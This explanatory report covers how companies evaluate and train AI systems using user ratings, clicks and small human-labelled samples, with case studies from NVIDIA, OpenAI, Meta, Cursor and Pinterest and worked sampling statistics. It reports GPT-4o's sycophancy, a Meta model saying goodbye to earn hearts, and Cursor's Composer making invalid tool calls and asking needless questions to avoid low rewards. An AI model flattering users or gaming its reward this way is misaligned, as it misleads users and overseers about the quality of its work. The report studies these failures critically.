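Rephrasing errors happen when the assistant turns a question into the wrong search queries. One employee asked about the "RESS planning team", and the assistant searched for "Resource Planning" because it didn't recognize RESS as short for Real Estate & Site Services. Another, in the Netherlands, asked about payday, and the assistant looked up pay dates in the United States.

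People checked 250 of the complaints for these errors and found ten, or 4 percent. Shukla and colleagues give a rate of 3.2 percent, or about 16 of the 495, which they call an extrapolation. The extrapolation is weak because all 250 were questions for the SharePoint component, where internal acronyms may cause more trouble than in questions about the cafeteria.

Routing and rephrasing together account for about 42 complaints, or 8.5 percent. The remaining 453 are grouped as "other errors". Shukla and colleagues conclude from the results that retrieval, ranking and the writing of answers need more work, but they give no counts. Some of the 453 may not be errors, because an employee can dislike a correct answer, such as one about vacation days. NVIDIA fixed the two faults it had identified but left most of the complaints undiagnosed.

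### Retraining the router

The team built the router's dataset from the 32 corrected cases and the 729 questions whose answers employees had liked. Removing duplicates left 685 examples, and the team used 60 percent for training and 40 percent for testing. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to replace the original router, a 70-billion-parameter version.

| Router | Accuracy | Response time |
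|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, original | 96% | 0.26 s |
| 8 billion, untrained for the task | 14% | 0.08 s |
| 8 billion, with tuned instructions | 86% | 0.08 s |
| 8 billion, fine-tuned | 96% | 0.08 s |

The new router is about a tenth of the size of the old one and responds 70 percent faster, and NVIDIA says it runs on one GPU instead of two. Accuracy was 96 percent both before and after the retraining, so the retraining did not reduce routing errors overall. Even a version with one billion parameters reached 94 percent after fine-tuning.

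It is also unclear how much the new router learned from the experts' corrections. If the test set had the same share of corrected questions as the full dataset, about 13 of its 274 questions were corrected ones. The liked questions probably kept the old router's choice as the right answer, although Shukla and colleagues do not say so. If so, a model that copied all of the old router's choices, including its mistakes, would score about 95 percent. A separate score for the corrected questions would show how much the new router learned from them, but the only such evidence is one example, a question about Canadian vacation days that now reaches the policies component.

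### Turning four failures into 5,000 examples

Ten rephrasing errors are too few to train a model on, so the team used them to produce synthetic data, which is written by a language model. People first wrote better search queries for the failures. For the Dutch payday question, these were "payday schedule netherlands" and "netherlands pay days". The team then put four of the ten corrected examples in the prompt for a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, along with the content of a SharePoint page. The model wrote questions that the page could answer and at least two search queries for each. Repeating this across SharePoint produced about 5,000 examples.

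The team fine-tuned another 8-billion-parameter model on 80 percent of the examples and kept 10 percent, about 500, for the final test. It scored 77.5 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for the original 70-billion-parameter model, and took 1.1 seconds instead of 1.9. The gain of 3.7 percentage points equals 18 or 19 test questions, so it could be due to chance.

A synthetic test like this can show whether a model applies the pattern in its training examples to new questions, and it is easy to repeat whenever the model changes. But the same generator wrote both the training and the test questions from the same four failures. Only the fine-tuned model had been trained on thousands of answers in the generator's style, so part of the gain may come from matching that style. If the generator got an acronym wrong, the test would count the same error as correct.

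The test also cannot show how often real employees run into the fault, or whether better search queries lead to better answers. The team would need real questions to find out. It could have used the six diagnosed failures it had not used as examples, but that is a small sample, and new complaints collected after the release would be better. Shukla and colleagues show that the RESS question now gets a correct answer, but they do not report whether the share of complaints fell.

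### What diagnosis costs

NVIDIA's experience suggests that a team can fix a recurring fault using a few well-understood failures, because a model can write the thousands of variations needed for training. People still had to discover that the assistant was misreading acronyms and ignoring locations. Shukla and colleagues found that reading the 250 complaints was too slow to work at scale, though they don't report how many hours it took. If each complaint took six minutes, reading them all would take 25 hours, or two and a half hours for every rephrasing error found. At the same rate, checking the grader's 140 flags would take 14 hours, or less than half an hour for every confirmed routing error.

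The number of complaints grows with the number of users, but a company can read a random sample of the complaints, as it can when measuring an error rate. If customers of the 5,000-ticket support desk complained about 1.9 percent of the answers, reading all 95 complaints would take nine and a half hours a day. Reading a random sample of 200 complaints would take 20 hours in total. If one fault caused 4 percent of complaints, the sample would include about eight cases of it, twice as many as NVIDIA used to generate its synthetic data.

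## Training on user ratings and clicks at OpenAI and Cursor

Some developers skip the diagnosis that NVIDIA's team attempted and train directly on users' reactions, because users are the only source of feedback that grows with volume without the company hiring anyone. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, receives over 400 million requests a day for its code-completion model. Reviewing each request for five seconds would take more than 550,000 hours a day, but users provide feedback by accepting or ignoring suggestions as they work.

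Companies use these reactions mainly to train models, and also to measure whether a new version is better than the old one. Both uses depend on users preferring the outputs the company wants more of. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users had liked in a trial, but withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained that the model had become fawning, according to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* The usual term for this is sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive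 actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data.

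Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which try a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said it felt slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and they did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

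The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it counted some of the same clicks that training had rewarded. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good. OpenAI had plenty of feedback, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But a larger trial would only have measured the same clicks more precisely. A few testers' vague sense that something was wrong was better evidence of the problem.

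OpenAI's timeline is well established, but its explanation of the cause is less certain. On April 29, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." Three days later, it gave a more cautious "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI believes these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data likely amplified the shift. It did not publish a comparison with a model trained without that data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

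OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavior problems block a launch, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, improve its other tests and let some users try certain releases early. Letting testers overrule the ratings is probably the most useful of these changes, because it keeps one source of human judgment separate from the signal used in training.

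### A controlled comparison at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight training gave to heart reactions from users of Meta's chatbot. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of this kind. Users give a heart to about 0.1 percent of messages, so the team first trained a reward model to predict how likely a response is to get one. They trained it on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. They then used its predictions to train the Llama models, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

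| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The rates of heart reactions come from a live test with at least a million prompts for each version. A million prompts bring only about 1,000 hearts at the baseline rate, so even a test this large is imprecise. It measured a 9.7 percent gain, but the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 19 percent.

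The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to users who were still talking. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

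A company could easily spot the goodbyes, but other faults would be harder to see. The reward model sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores, and it distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual responses. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using it only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Their results make OpenAI's explanation more believable, since giving users' approval more weight did make the model less helpful, but they cannot show what happened inside GPT-4o.

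The method also requires many users. At Meta's rate, collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages. A support desk with 5,000 tickets a day would get five hearts a day and take 55 years to collect that many. A smaller dataset might be enough for a narrower task, but few companies could train this way on their own customers' ratings.

### Accepted and rejected code at Cursor

Users' behavior produces many more signals than their ratings do. Cursor's completion model, Tab, predicts a developer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows a suggestion, which the developer can accept by pressing Tab. A rejection gives Cursor feedback and also keeps the unwanted code out of the file, so Cursor does not have to correct it.

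Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10 percent chance loses 0.15. To maximize its reward, the model should show a suggestion only when the chance is above 25 percent. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code.

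Cursor adjusts the model with a policy gradient, a way of estimating which changes to the weights would raise the average reward:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)]

Here θ is the model's weights, J is the average reward, and s is the state of the developer's code. The action a is either a suggestion or the choice to show nothing, π is the probability the model gives that action, R is the reward it earned, and E means averaging over many cases. The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward pushes the model toward accepted suggestions and away from rejected ones.

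The average is correct only if the actions came from the current model, so after each change to the weights, Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new data before it can take another training step. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests at its average rate.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If developers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. Developers are interrupted much less often, but this doesn't show that the model writes better code.

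### A new coding model every five hours

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process as of March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then runs automated tests to check that the new version is no worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

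In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and response delays fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no starting rates or margins of error. User reactions are only part of Composer's training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, including some that ask the model to rebuild features deleted from working software.

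Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores. It reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are requests in a set format, and Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. A discarded example could not lower Composer's score, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

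In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and there was no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the share of responses with edits kept falling until Cursor changed the reward. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which is sensible when nobody has asked for a suggestion, but a developer who asks Composer to fix a bug still has the bug if Composer does nothing.

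Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to go unnoticed in live use, because real users are trying to get something done and each exploit works like a bug report. This is true of failures users notice, but Cursor found the falling edit rate through its own monitoring. Someone still had to decide that fewer edits were a bad sign and work out the cause. The time this skilled work takes depends on how often the reward or the model changes, and hardly at all on the number of requests.

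Cursor has also looked for better signals than immediate acceptance. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe a "Keep Rate", the share of an AI agent's code still present after fixed periods. A language model also reads users' replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message. Cursor uses both signals for measurement in A/B tests. In one test, a more expensive model for summarizing conversations made so little difference that the company dropped the idea.

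Keep Rate gives errors some time to surface, but code can also survive because nobody has looked at it closely. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a finding that maintainers merged 83.8 percent of 567 code contributions written with Anthropic's Claude Code, but leaves open whether such high acceptance leads to lasting quality. Acceptance also varies with seniority. Cursor found that junior developers accept Tab's suggestions more readily than senior developers do, while senior developers more readily accept code from AI agents. A company that hires many juniors could therefore see its acceptance rates change even if the models stay the same.

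### Learning from what users write

A follow-up message such as "the y-axis has no label" gives a developer more information than a click does. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that users retried a request with some feedback in 26.5 percent of their messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million public ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25 percent of the messages expressed praise.

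They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model revise replies using such feedback, then trained it to prefer the revisions. The model was given a summary of each user's preferences, and an automated grader compared its answers with ChatGPT's originals. The share of comparisons it won rose from 31.3 to 54.9 percent. When the model rewrote the same kind of replies without seeing the feedback, it still won 47.3 percent. About two thirds of the gain therefore did not depend on what users had written, although their complaints had helped select the replies to rewrite.

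The raw data was also very noisy, with poor prompts, harmful feedback and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier request. Training raised the score by about 23 points when a filter removed low-quality examples, but by only 2.5 points without the filter. Filtering also made a large difference at Airbnb, but trained support workers provided the labels there.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got more discouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained smaller models on 20,000 rewrites of each kind. With WildChat data, one model scored 6.86 on a test of short questions when trained on the rewrites that used complaints, and 6.38 when trained on those written from scratch. On a test of longer and harder requests, it scored 23.4 with the complaint-based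 rewrites and 28.0 with the others, compared with 26.0 before any training.

Praise was no more reliable as a guide, since Liu and colleagues found that users of a site for comparing chatbots often praised a model for going along with harmful requests. Feedback was also hard to find. A language model that had to classify every message in a conversation detected only 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback.

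Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that automated graders undervalue the feedback. They inserted errors into good answers to difficult prompts, many about math and code, and had models revise the answers with and without feedback explaining the fix. A larger model corrected 96 percent of the errors with the feedback and 86 percent without it. When only the revision made with feedback was correct, a grader comparing the two revisions preferred it just 55 percent of the time.

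In real conversations, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 70 to 89 percent and a smaller model's from 26 to 53 percent. These figures are less reliable, because the automated check on whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human reviewers (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The experiments are good evidence that written feedback helps a model correct the reply in question. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model on the revisions, so they did not test whether the feedback would also improve its later replies.

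They also tested feedback with different levels of detail. The smaller model fixed 49 percent of inserted errors with no feedback, 60 percent when told only that something was wrong, 66 percent when told what was wrong and 81 percent when told how to fix it. A thumbs-down is at the low end of that range. Even detailed feedback may reflect one user's preferences, though. In real conversations, a model judged that only 48 percent of it should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, if a user wanted a vegan recipe but forgot to say so, their complaint doesn't show that the original recipe was faulty.

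### When a customer likes the wrong answer

Implicit feedback is most trustworthy when users see the outcome soon, can judge it and suffer the consequences of an error. Developers often meet all three conditions. If a suggested line of code is wrong, the program may fail within minutes, and the developer knows what it was supposed to do and has to repair it. None of the conditions holds when a developer accepts code with a security flaw that is discovered a year later. Longer tasks also delay the outcome. Composer's users currently respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect AI agents to work for several hours at a time, which would bring fewer but clearer judgments.

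At the 5,000-ticket support desk, implicit feedback works well for password resets. Customers find out whether the instructions worked as soon as they try to log in, and they come back if the instructions failed.

A customer may give a thumbs-up to a refund that the AI agent should have refused. Suppose a company allows refunds within 30 days, and the agent wrongly agrees to one after 45. The customer doesn't know the rule and clicks thumbs-up, and the ticket closes as resolved. If the company honors the promise, it pays for the error. If it refuses, the customer may return a week later with a new complaint, long after the thumbs-up was used in training.

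A correct refusal would probably have received a worse rating. Suppose 6 percent of customers who hear "yes" click thumbs-up and 1 percent click thumbs-down, while 1 percent of those who hear "no" click thumbs-up and 8 percent click thumbs-down. If each thumbs-up counts as +1 and each thumbs-down as −1, agreeing averages 0.05 per ticket and refusing averages −0.07. Training on these scores would favor agreeing regardless of the policy, and more tickets would only make that bias more consistent.

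The desk could leave refund tickets out of training on user ratings and clicks and have ordinary software compare the purchase date with the policy. It could also wait for a better signal, such as whether the finance department paid the refund the AI agent promised. Requests that call for judgment, such as a claim that goods arrived damaged, still need someone who knows the company's exceptions. At six minutes each, a support worker could check 20 randomly chosen refund tickets a day in two hours, and could find wrong approvals that had pleased the customer. After 20 working days the desk would have 400 judgments, enough for a usable error rate on refunds.

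## Estimating quality from a small human-labelled sample at Pinterest

A support desk that reads 20 random refund tickets a day can get a usable error rate within a month, even if customers send ten times as many tickets. This works as long as the company wants one overall rate for a fairly common kind of error. Pinterest, a platform for saving and sharing images, has a harder task. It wants a daily measure of how often users see content that breaks its rules, which happens rarely.

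### The size of a random sample

If a share p of answers is wrong, the share found in a random sample of n answers will fall within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the true figure about 95 percent of the time. Setting this margin equal to d and solving for n gives the number of human labels required:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating an error rate of 5 percent to within one percentage point takes a sample of about 1,825 tickets (n). The formula leaves out the total number of tickets because it assumes the sample is a negligible part of them. If the sample is a large part of the total, and the company only wants the error rate for that batch, the finite-population correction reduces the sample to n / (1 + (n − 1)/N), where N is the number of tickets in the batch.

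| Tickets in the period | Labels needed | Coverage | Hours at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (one day) | 1,340 | 27% | 134 |
| 150,000 (one month) | 1,803 | 1.2% | 180 |
| 1.5 million | 1,823 | 0.12% | 182 |

Three hundred times as many tickets require only 36 percent more labels. The number of labels depends far more on the margin of error, and narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 7,300. It also depends on the error rate, which the desk has to guess in advance. If the error rate turned out to be 10 percent, a one-point margin would take about 3,460 labels.

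### Where a small sample fails

A manager usually wants to know which kinds of ticket go wrong. If the desk has fifty ticket types and wants the same precision for each, it needs about 91,000 labels. With 3,000 tickets of each type a month, the finite-population correction lowers this to about 57,000, which is still 38 percent of all tickets and more than three times what ten reviewers can read. Dividing the overall sample of 1,803 labels among the fifty types leaves only 36 for each, with a margin of about seven points. A margin of three points per type is more realistic. It takes about 10,000 labels a month, enough to tell a type with 5 percent errors from one with 15 percent.

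Rare errors are even harder to measure. If a share p of tickets contains an error, the chance that n random tickets contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p, a result known as the rule of three. To rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, reviewers must check about 30,000 tickets and find no errors. At six minutes each, that takes 3,000 hours. If they find one error, they need about 47,000 reviews in total to support the same claim. Even if the system makes the error in only 1 of 20,000 tickets, the chance of finding none in 30,000 reviews is 22 percent.

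For types of violation that users very rarely see on its social networks, Meta estimates only an upper limit on their share of views, because a precise figure would require a very large sample.

Because quality can drift, a sample reflects only the period it came from, and the desk has to draw a new one whenever it wants a current figure. With a one-point margin, a monthly estimate takes 60 tickets a day, or six hours of one reviewer's time. A weekly estimate takes about 250 a day, and a daily one takes 1,340, more than twice what ten reviewers can read. The monthly samples would usually reveal a rise in errors from 5 to 7 percent but would usually miss a rise from 5 to 6.

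### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest used to measure policy violations monthly or quarterly because having people label samples of content was slow and expensive. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes its current system, which had by then run daily for over a year. A language model assigns most of the labels, and people check the model. The system measures content that users post rather than an AI system's answers, but a company looking for rare errors among millions of answers has the same sampling problem.

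Pinterest estimates prevalence, the share of views that went to violating content on a given day. Tens of millions of images and videos may receive views in a day, and Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for each policy area. A plain random sample would contain few violations, so Pinterest selects items with probability roughly proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from its existing safety models. If two items have the same number of views and risk scores of 0.02 and 0.5, the riskier one is about 25 times as likely to enter the sample.

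Such a sample contains far too many violations to represent the platform. Pinterest compensates with inverse-probability weighting, in which each item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

prevalence = Σ(CᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(Cᵢ/pᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is the item's number of views, Yᵢ is 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and pᵢ is its chance of selection on each draw. In the example, the item with the lower risk score counts 25 times as much as the other.

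The same method works for support tickets. Suppose a risk score flags 500 of the day's 5,000 tickets. Errors appear in 160 of the flagged tickets and 90 of the other 4,500, so the true error rate is 5 percent. Reviewers read 200 random tickets from each group and find, on average, 64 errors in the flagged group and four in the other. The raw error rate in the sample is 17 percent. But each flagged ticket in the sample represents 2.5 tickets and each of the others represents 22.5, so the estimated total is 64 × 2.5 + 4 × 22.5 = 250 errors, or 5 percent.

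The reviewers would find 68 errors this way instead of about 20, which is very useful if they want to correct them. The estimate improves much less, with a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points compared with 2.0 for a plain random sample of 400. This is because most of the uncertainty comes from the few errors found among the supposedly safe tickets.

Risk-weighted sampling helps more when violations are rare. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues where 0.5 percent of items were violations, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5 to 1.9 percent and narrowed the confidence interval by 46 percent. Without the risk score, an interval that narrow would take about 3.4 times as many labels. In production, using the score raised that share by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

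Giving the risk score too much influence over selection makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide because a few unlikely selections carried very large weights. Every item also needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot account for violations that could never enter the sample. An outdated risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In the simulation, a badly degraded score widened the interval by 63 percent, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3 percent of the true value.

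Pinterest also uses one daily sample to break down results by country, part of the app and age of content. It can do this because it stores where each sampled item was viewed, provided each group contains enough sampled items. For A/B tests, even labels from a language model became too expensive. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) describes how Pinterest instead calibrates a cheaper score against labelled content once, then uses the score alone to compare versions of the product.

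### How people check Pinterest's labels

Weighting removes the bias from the choice of items, but it does nothing about wrong labels. If the model detects a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable content, the measured prevalence is:

measured = r × true + f × (1 − true)

When violations are rare, false alarms cause most of the measurement error. Suppose 0.1 percent of views go to violating content, and the model detects 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else. The measured rate is then 0.19 percent, almost twice the true one, even though the model classifies about 99.9 percent of views correctly.

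Pinterest can reverse the error with the Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from epidemiology:

true = (measured − f) / (r − f)

People label a random part of the daily sample to estimate r and f. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure and corrects it when false alarms reach about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model and people approaches the smallest change it wants to detect. The uncorrected figure is reasonable for following a trend, since a constant bias doesn't affect the direction of change. It is less suitable for a company that has promised customers or a regulator a particular error rate.

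Pinterest also keeps a "golden set" of examples labelled by policy specialists. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes two regular checks that use it. The first tests the model on newly added examples to see whether it still performs well as content changes. The second retests the model on an old version of the set, with the same instructions, to see whether the software has changed. When a policy changes, the specialists relabel the existing examples, which shows how many decisions the new policy reverses.

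The golden set cannot replace the random sample. For adult content, Tian and colleagues balanced the set between violations and acceptable content and deliberately chose unusual examples, so the model's false-alarm rate on it may be far from its rate on ordinary images. Similarly, a support desk's collection of difficult test tickets is good for comparing two graders but gives a poor estimate of how often customers get wrong answers.

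People make labelling errors too. In two policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three trained reviewers scored about three percentage points higher than a single reviewer on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed violations and false alarms. A majority vote of three language-model labels scored 1.8 points below the single reviewer in one area and 0.6 points below in the other. That gap is small enough for routine labelling, but the policy specialists still have to decide the correct answer.

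Tian and colleagues report that replacing three human labels per item with a language model cut costs by a factor of more than 30. Dobi and colleagues give a more cautious estimate, a factor of more than ten compared with human review in general. Neither paper reports how many items people still check each day, so the savings don't show how much human work remains. Dobi and colleagues report that unclear policies and changes in subject matter often move the daily figure more than sampling error does. In those cases more machine labels won't help, and the experts have to settle what the policy means.

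### Correcting a grader with human labels

A company can get more out of a random audit by combining it with an automated grader's scores for every ticket. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. The grader scores all N tickets, people label a random n of them, and the company adds the average gap between the human labels and the grader's to the grader's overall rate:

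estimate = average of f over all tickets + average of (Y − f) over the labelled tickets

Y is 1 if a person judges the answer wrong and 0 otherwise, and f is the grader's verdict on the same scale. Suppose the grader flags 5.8 percent of a month's tickets. In a random sample of 800, it flags 6 percent and people find errors in 5 percent. The average of Y − f is therefore −1 percentage point, and adding this to 5.8 percent gives an estimate of 4.8 percent. The estimate is below the sample's 5 percent because the grader flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of the whole month.

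The method works even if the grader is biased, because the human labels measure the bias. The grader's accuracy affects only the precision. The 95 percent margin is:

1.96 × √(variance of (Y − f)/n + variance of f/N)

With many tickets, the second term is tiny, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from cases where the person and the grader disagree. Suppose 5 percent of answers are wrong and the grader errs on 2 percent of cases, split evenly between missed errors and false alarms. The variance of the gap between the human and grader labels is 0.02, compared with 0.0475 for the human labels alone, so a margin of error of one percentage point requires about 770 human labels instead of 1,825.

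A poor grader increases the number of human labels needed. Suppose it misses half the errors and wrongly flags 17.5 percent of all cases. It is right 80 percent of the time, but the gap between its labels and the human ones varies so much that the same margin of error takes about 6,800 human labels, so the company would do better to ignore the grader. When only 5 percent of answers are wrong, even a grader that is right 95 percent of the time doesn't help if its mistakes are evenly split between missed errors and false flags, because its disagreements with people vary slightly more than the human labels do.

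Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by multiplying the grader's verdicts by a weight λ:

estimate = λ × average of f over all tickets + average of (Y − λf) over the labelled tickets

A weight of 1 gives the plain method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the human ones. When there are many more tickets than labels, the best weight is the covariance of Y and f divided by the variance of f. The company then needs 1,825 × (1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human and automated verdicts. For the good grader, the best weight is 0.79 and the company needs about 690 labels. For the poor one, the best weight is 0.09 and the company needs about 1,770 labels, only 3 percent fewer than with human labels alone.

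Airbnb's grader for case summaries, which agreed with an expert 93.5 percent of the time, falls between the two. With its error rates, the plain method would take roughly 2,400 labels and the weighted method about 1,300.

| Grader | ρ² | Labels, plain method | Labels, weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,825 | 1,825 |
| Wrong on 2% of cases, evenly split | 0.62 | 770 | 690 |
| Airbnb's summary grader, approximately | 0.27 | 2,400 | 1,300 |
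| Misses half the errors, wrongly flags 17.5% of cases | 0.03 | 6,800 | 1,770 |

So a grader that looks impressive on accuracy may cut the human work by less than a third.

### Recent tests of corrected scores

In simulations reported in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the weighted method's confidence intervals were typically 35 to 55 percent narrower than the plain method's. The Rogan–Gladen correction did badly with weak graders because it divides by r − f. When the grader was right 60 percent of the time, r − f was only 0.2, and the correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as the weighted method's.

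Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested how good a grader must be for the correction to be worthwhile. The gains became useful when ρ² reached about 0.4, where the correction made a set of human labels as informative as one about 1.5 times larger. Below 0.2, the grader was too poor to use. By this standard, Airbnb's summary grader would be marginal. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system being compared. That is the minimum for the statistical method to work, and an error rate based on 30 labels would still be very imprecise.

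Uncorrected scores can mislead even when a grader agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality, where a standard test should have a false positive rate of 5 percent. With a biased grader whose agreement with people had a kappa of 0.81, often described as "almost perfect", the rate was about 37 percent. For example, a grader that gives higher scores to long answers can agree with people on most tickets and still favor whichever system writes more.

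A simple way to get more information from a grader is to ask for the probability that each answer is wrong instead of a yes or no. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) used three language models to assign category probabilities to news sentences, online comments and protest reports. It combined these with a few hundred human judgments to estimate differences between groups, such as how much more opinionated one kind of news outlet was than another. For comparison, it also reduced each set of probabilities to the single most likely category.

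Plain correction gave errors 3 to 21 percent smaller with probabilities than with single categories, across all nine combinations of model and dataset. On the comments and the protest reports, plain correction with single categories was less accurate than the human labels alone for all three models. With probabilities, it was more accurate than the human labels alone for all three models on the protest reports, but for only one on the comments.

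The most reliable approach was to use the human labels to learn how much to trust the model's probabilities, which resembles the weighted method. This beat human labels alone in all nine combinations. Judging by the size of the errors, adding the best model in each dataset was equivalent to having roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times as many human labels. Wang and Li estimated differences between groups, so the gain for a single error rate could be larger or smaller. Storing the probabilities takes no extra human time, and a company has little reason to discard them.

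All these methods need a random sample of human labels. Labels from complaints or from cases that support workers happened to handle cannot simply replace one. A company can use tickets chosen for their risk if it records each ticket's chance of selection and weights the labels accordingly. Arawjo also warns against using the same labels to improve the grader's instructions and then to correct its scores. The grader will look better on those tickets than on the rest, so the correction will be too small.

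### New versions need new labels

A correction may stop working when the company changes the AI system being evaluated. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had graders mark two models' answers to exam questions and measured grader quality as r − f, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A company can share a correction between versions only after people have labelled answers from both and found that the grader makes similar errors on each.

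Changing the grader can also change the score, even if the answers stay the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive graders from two model families and found that only one upgrade, between the two smallest models in one family, gave a robust improvement. At Pinterest, two leading models differed by 18 percentage points in the share of violations they detected in one policy area. A desk that upgraded its grader could therefore see its measured error rate jump suddenly even if its service to customers stayed the same.

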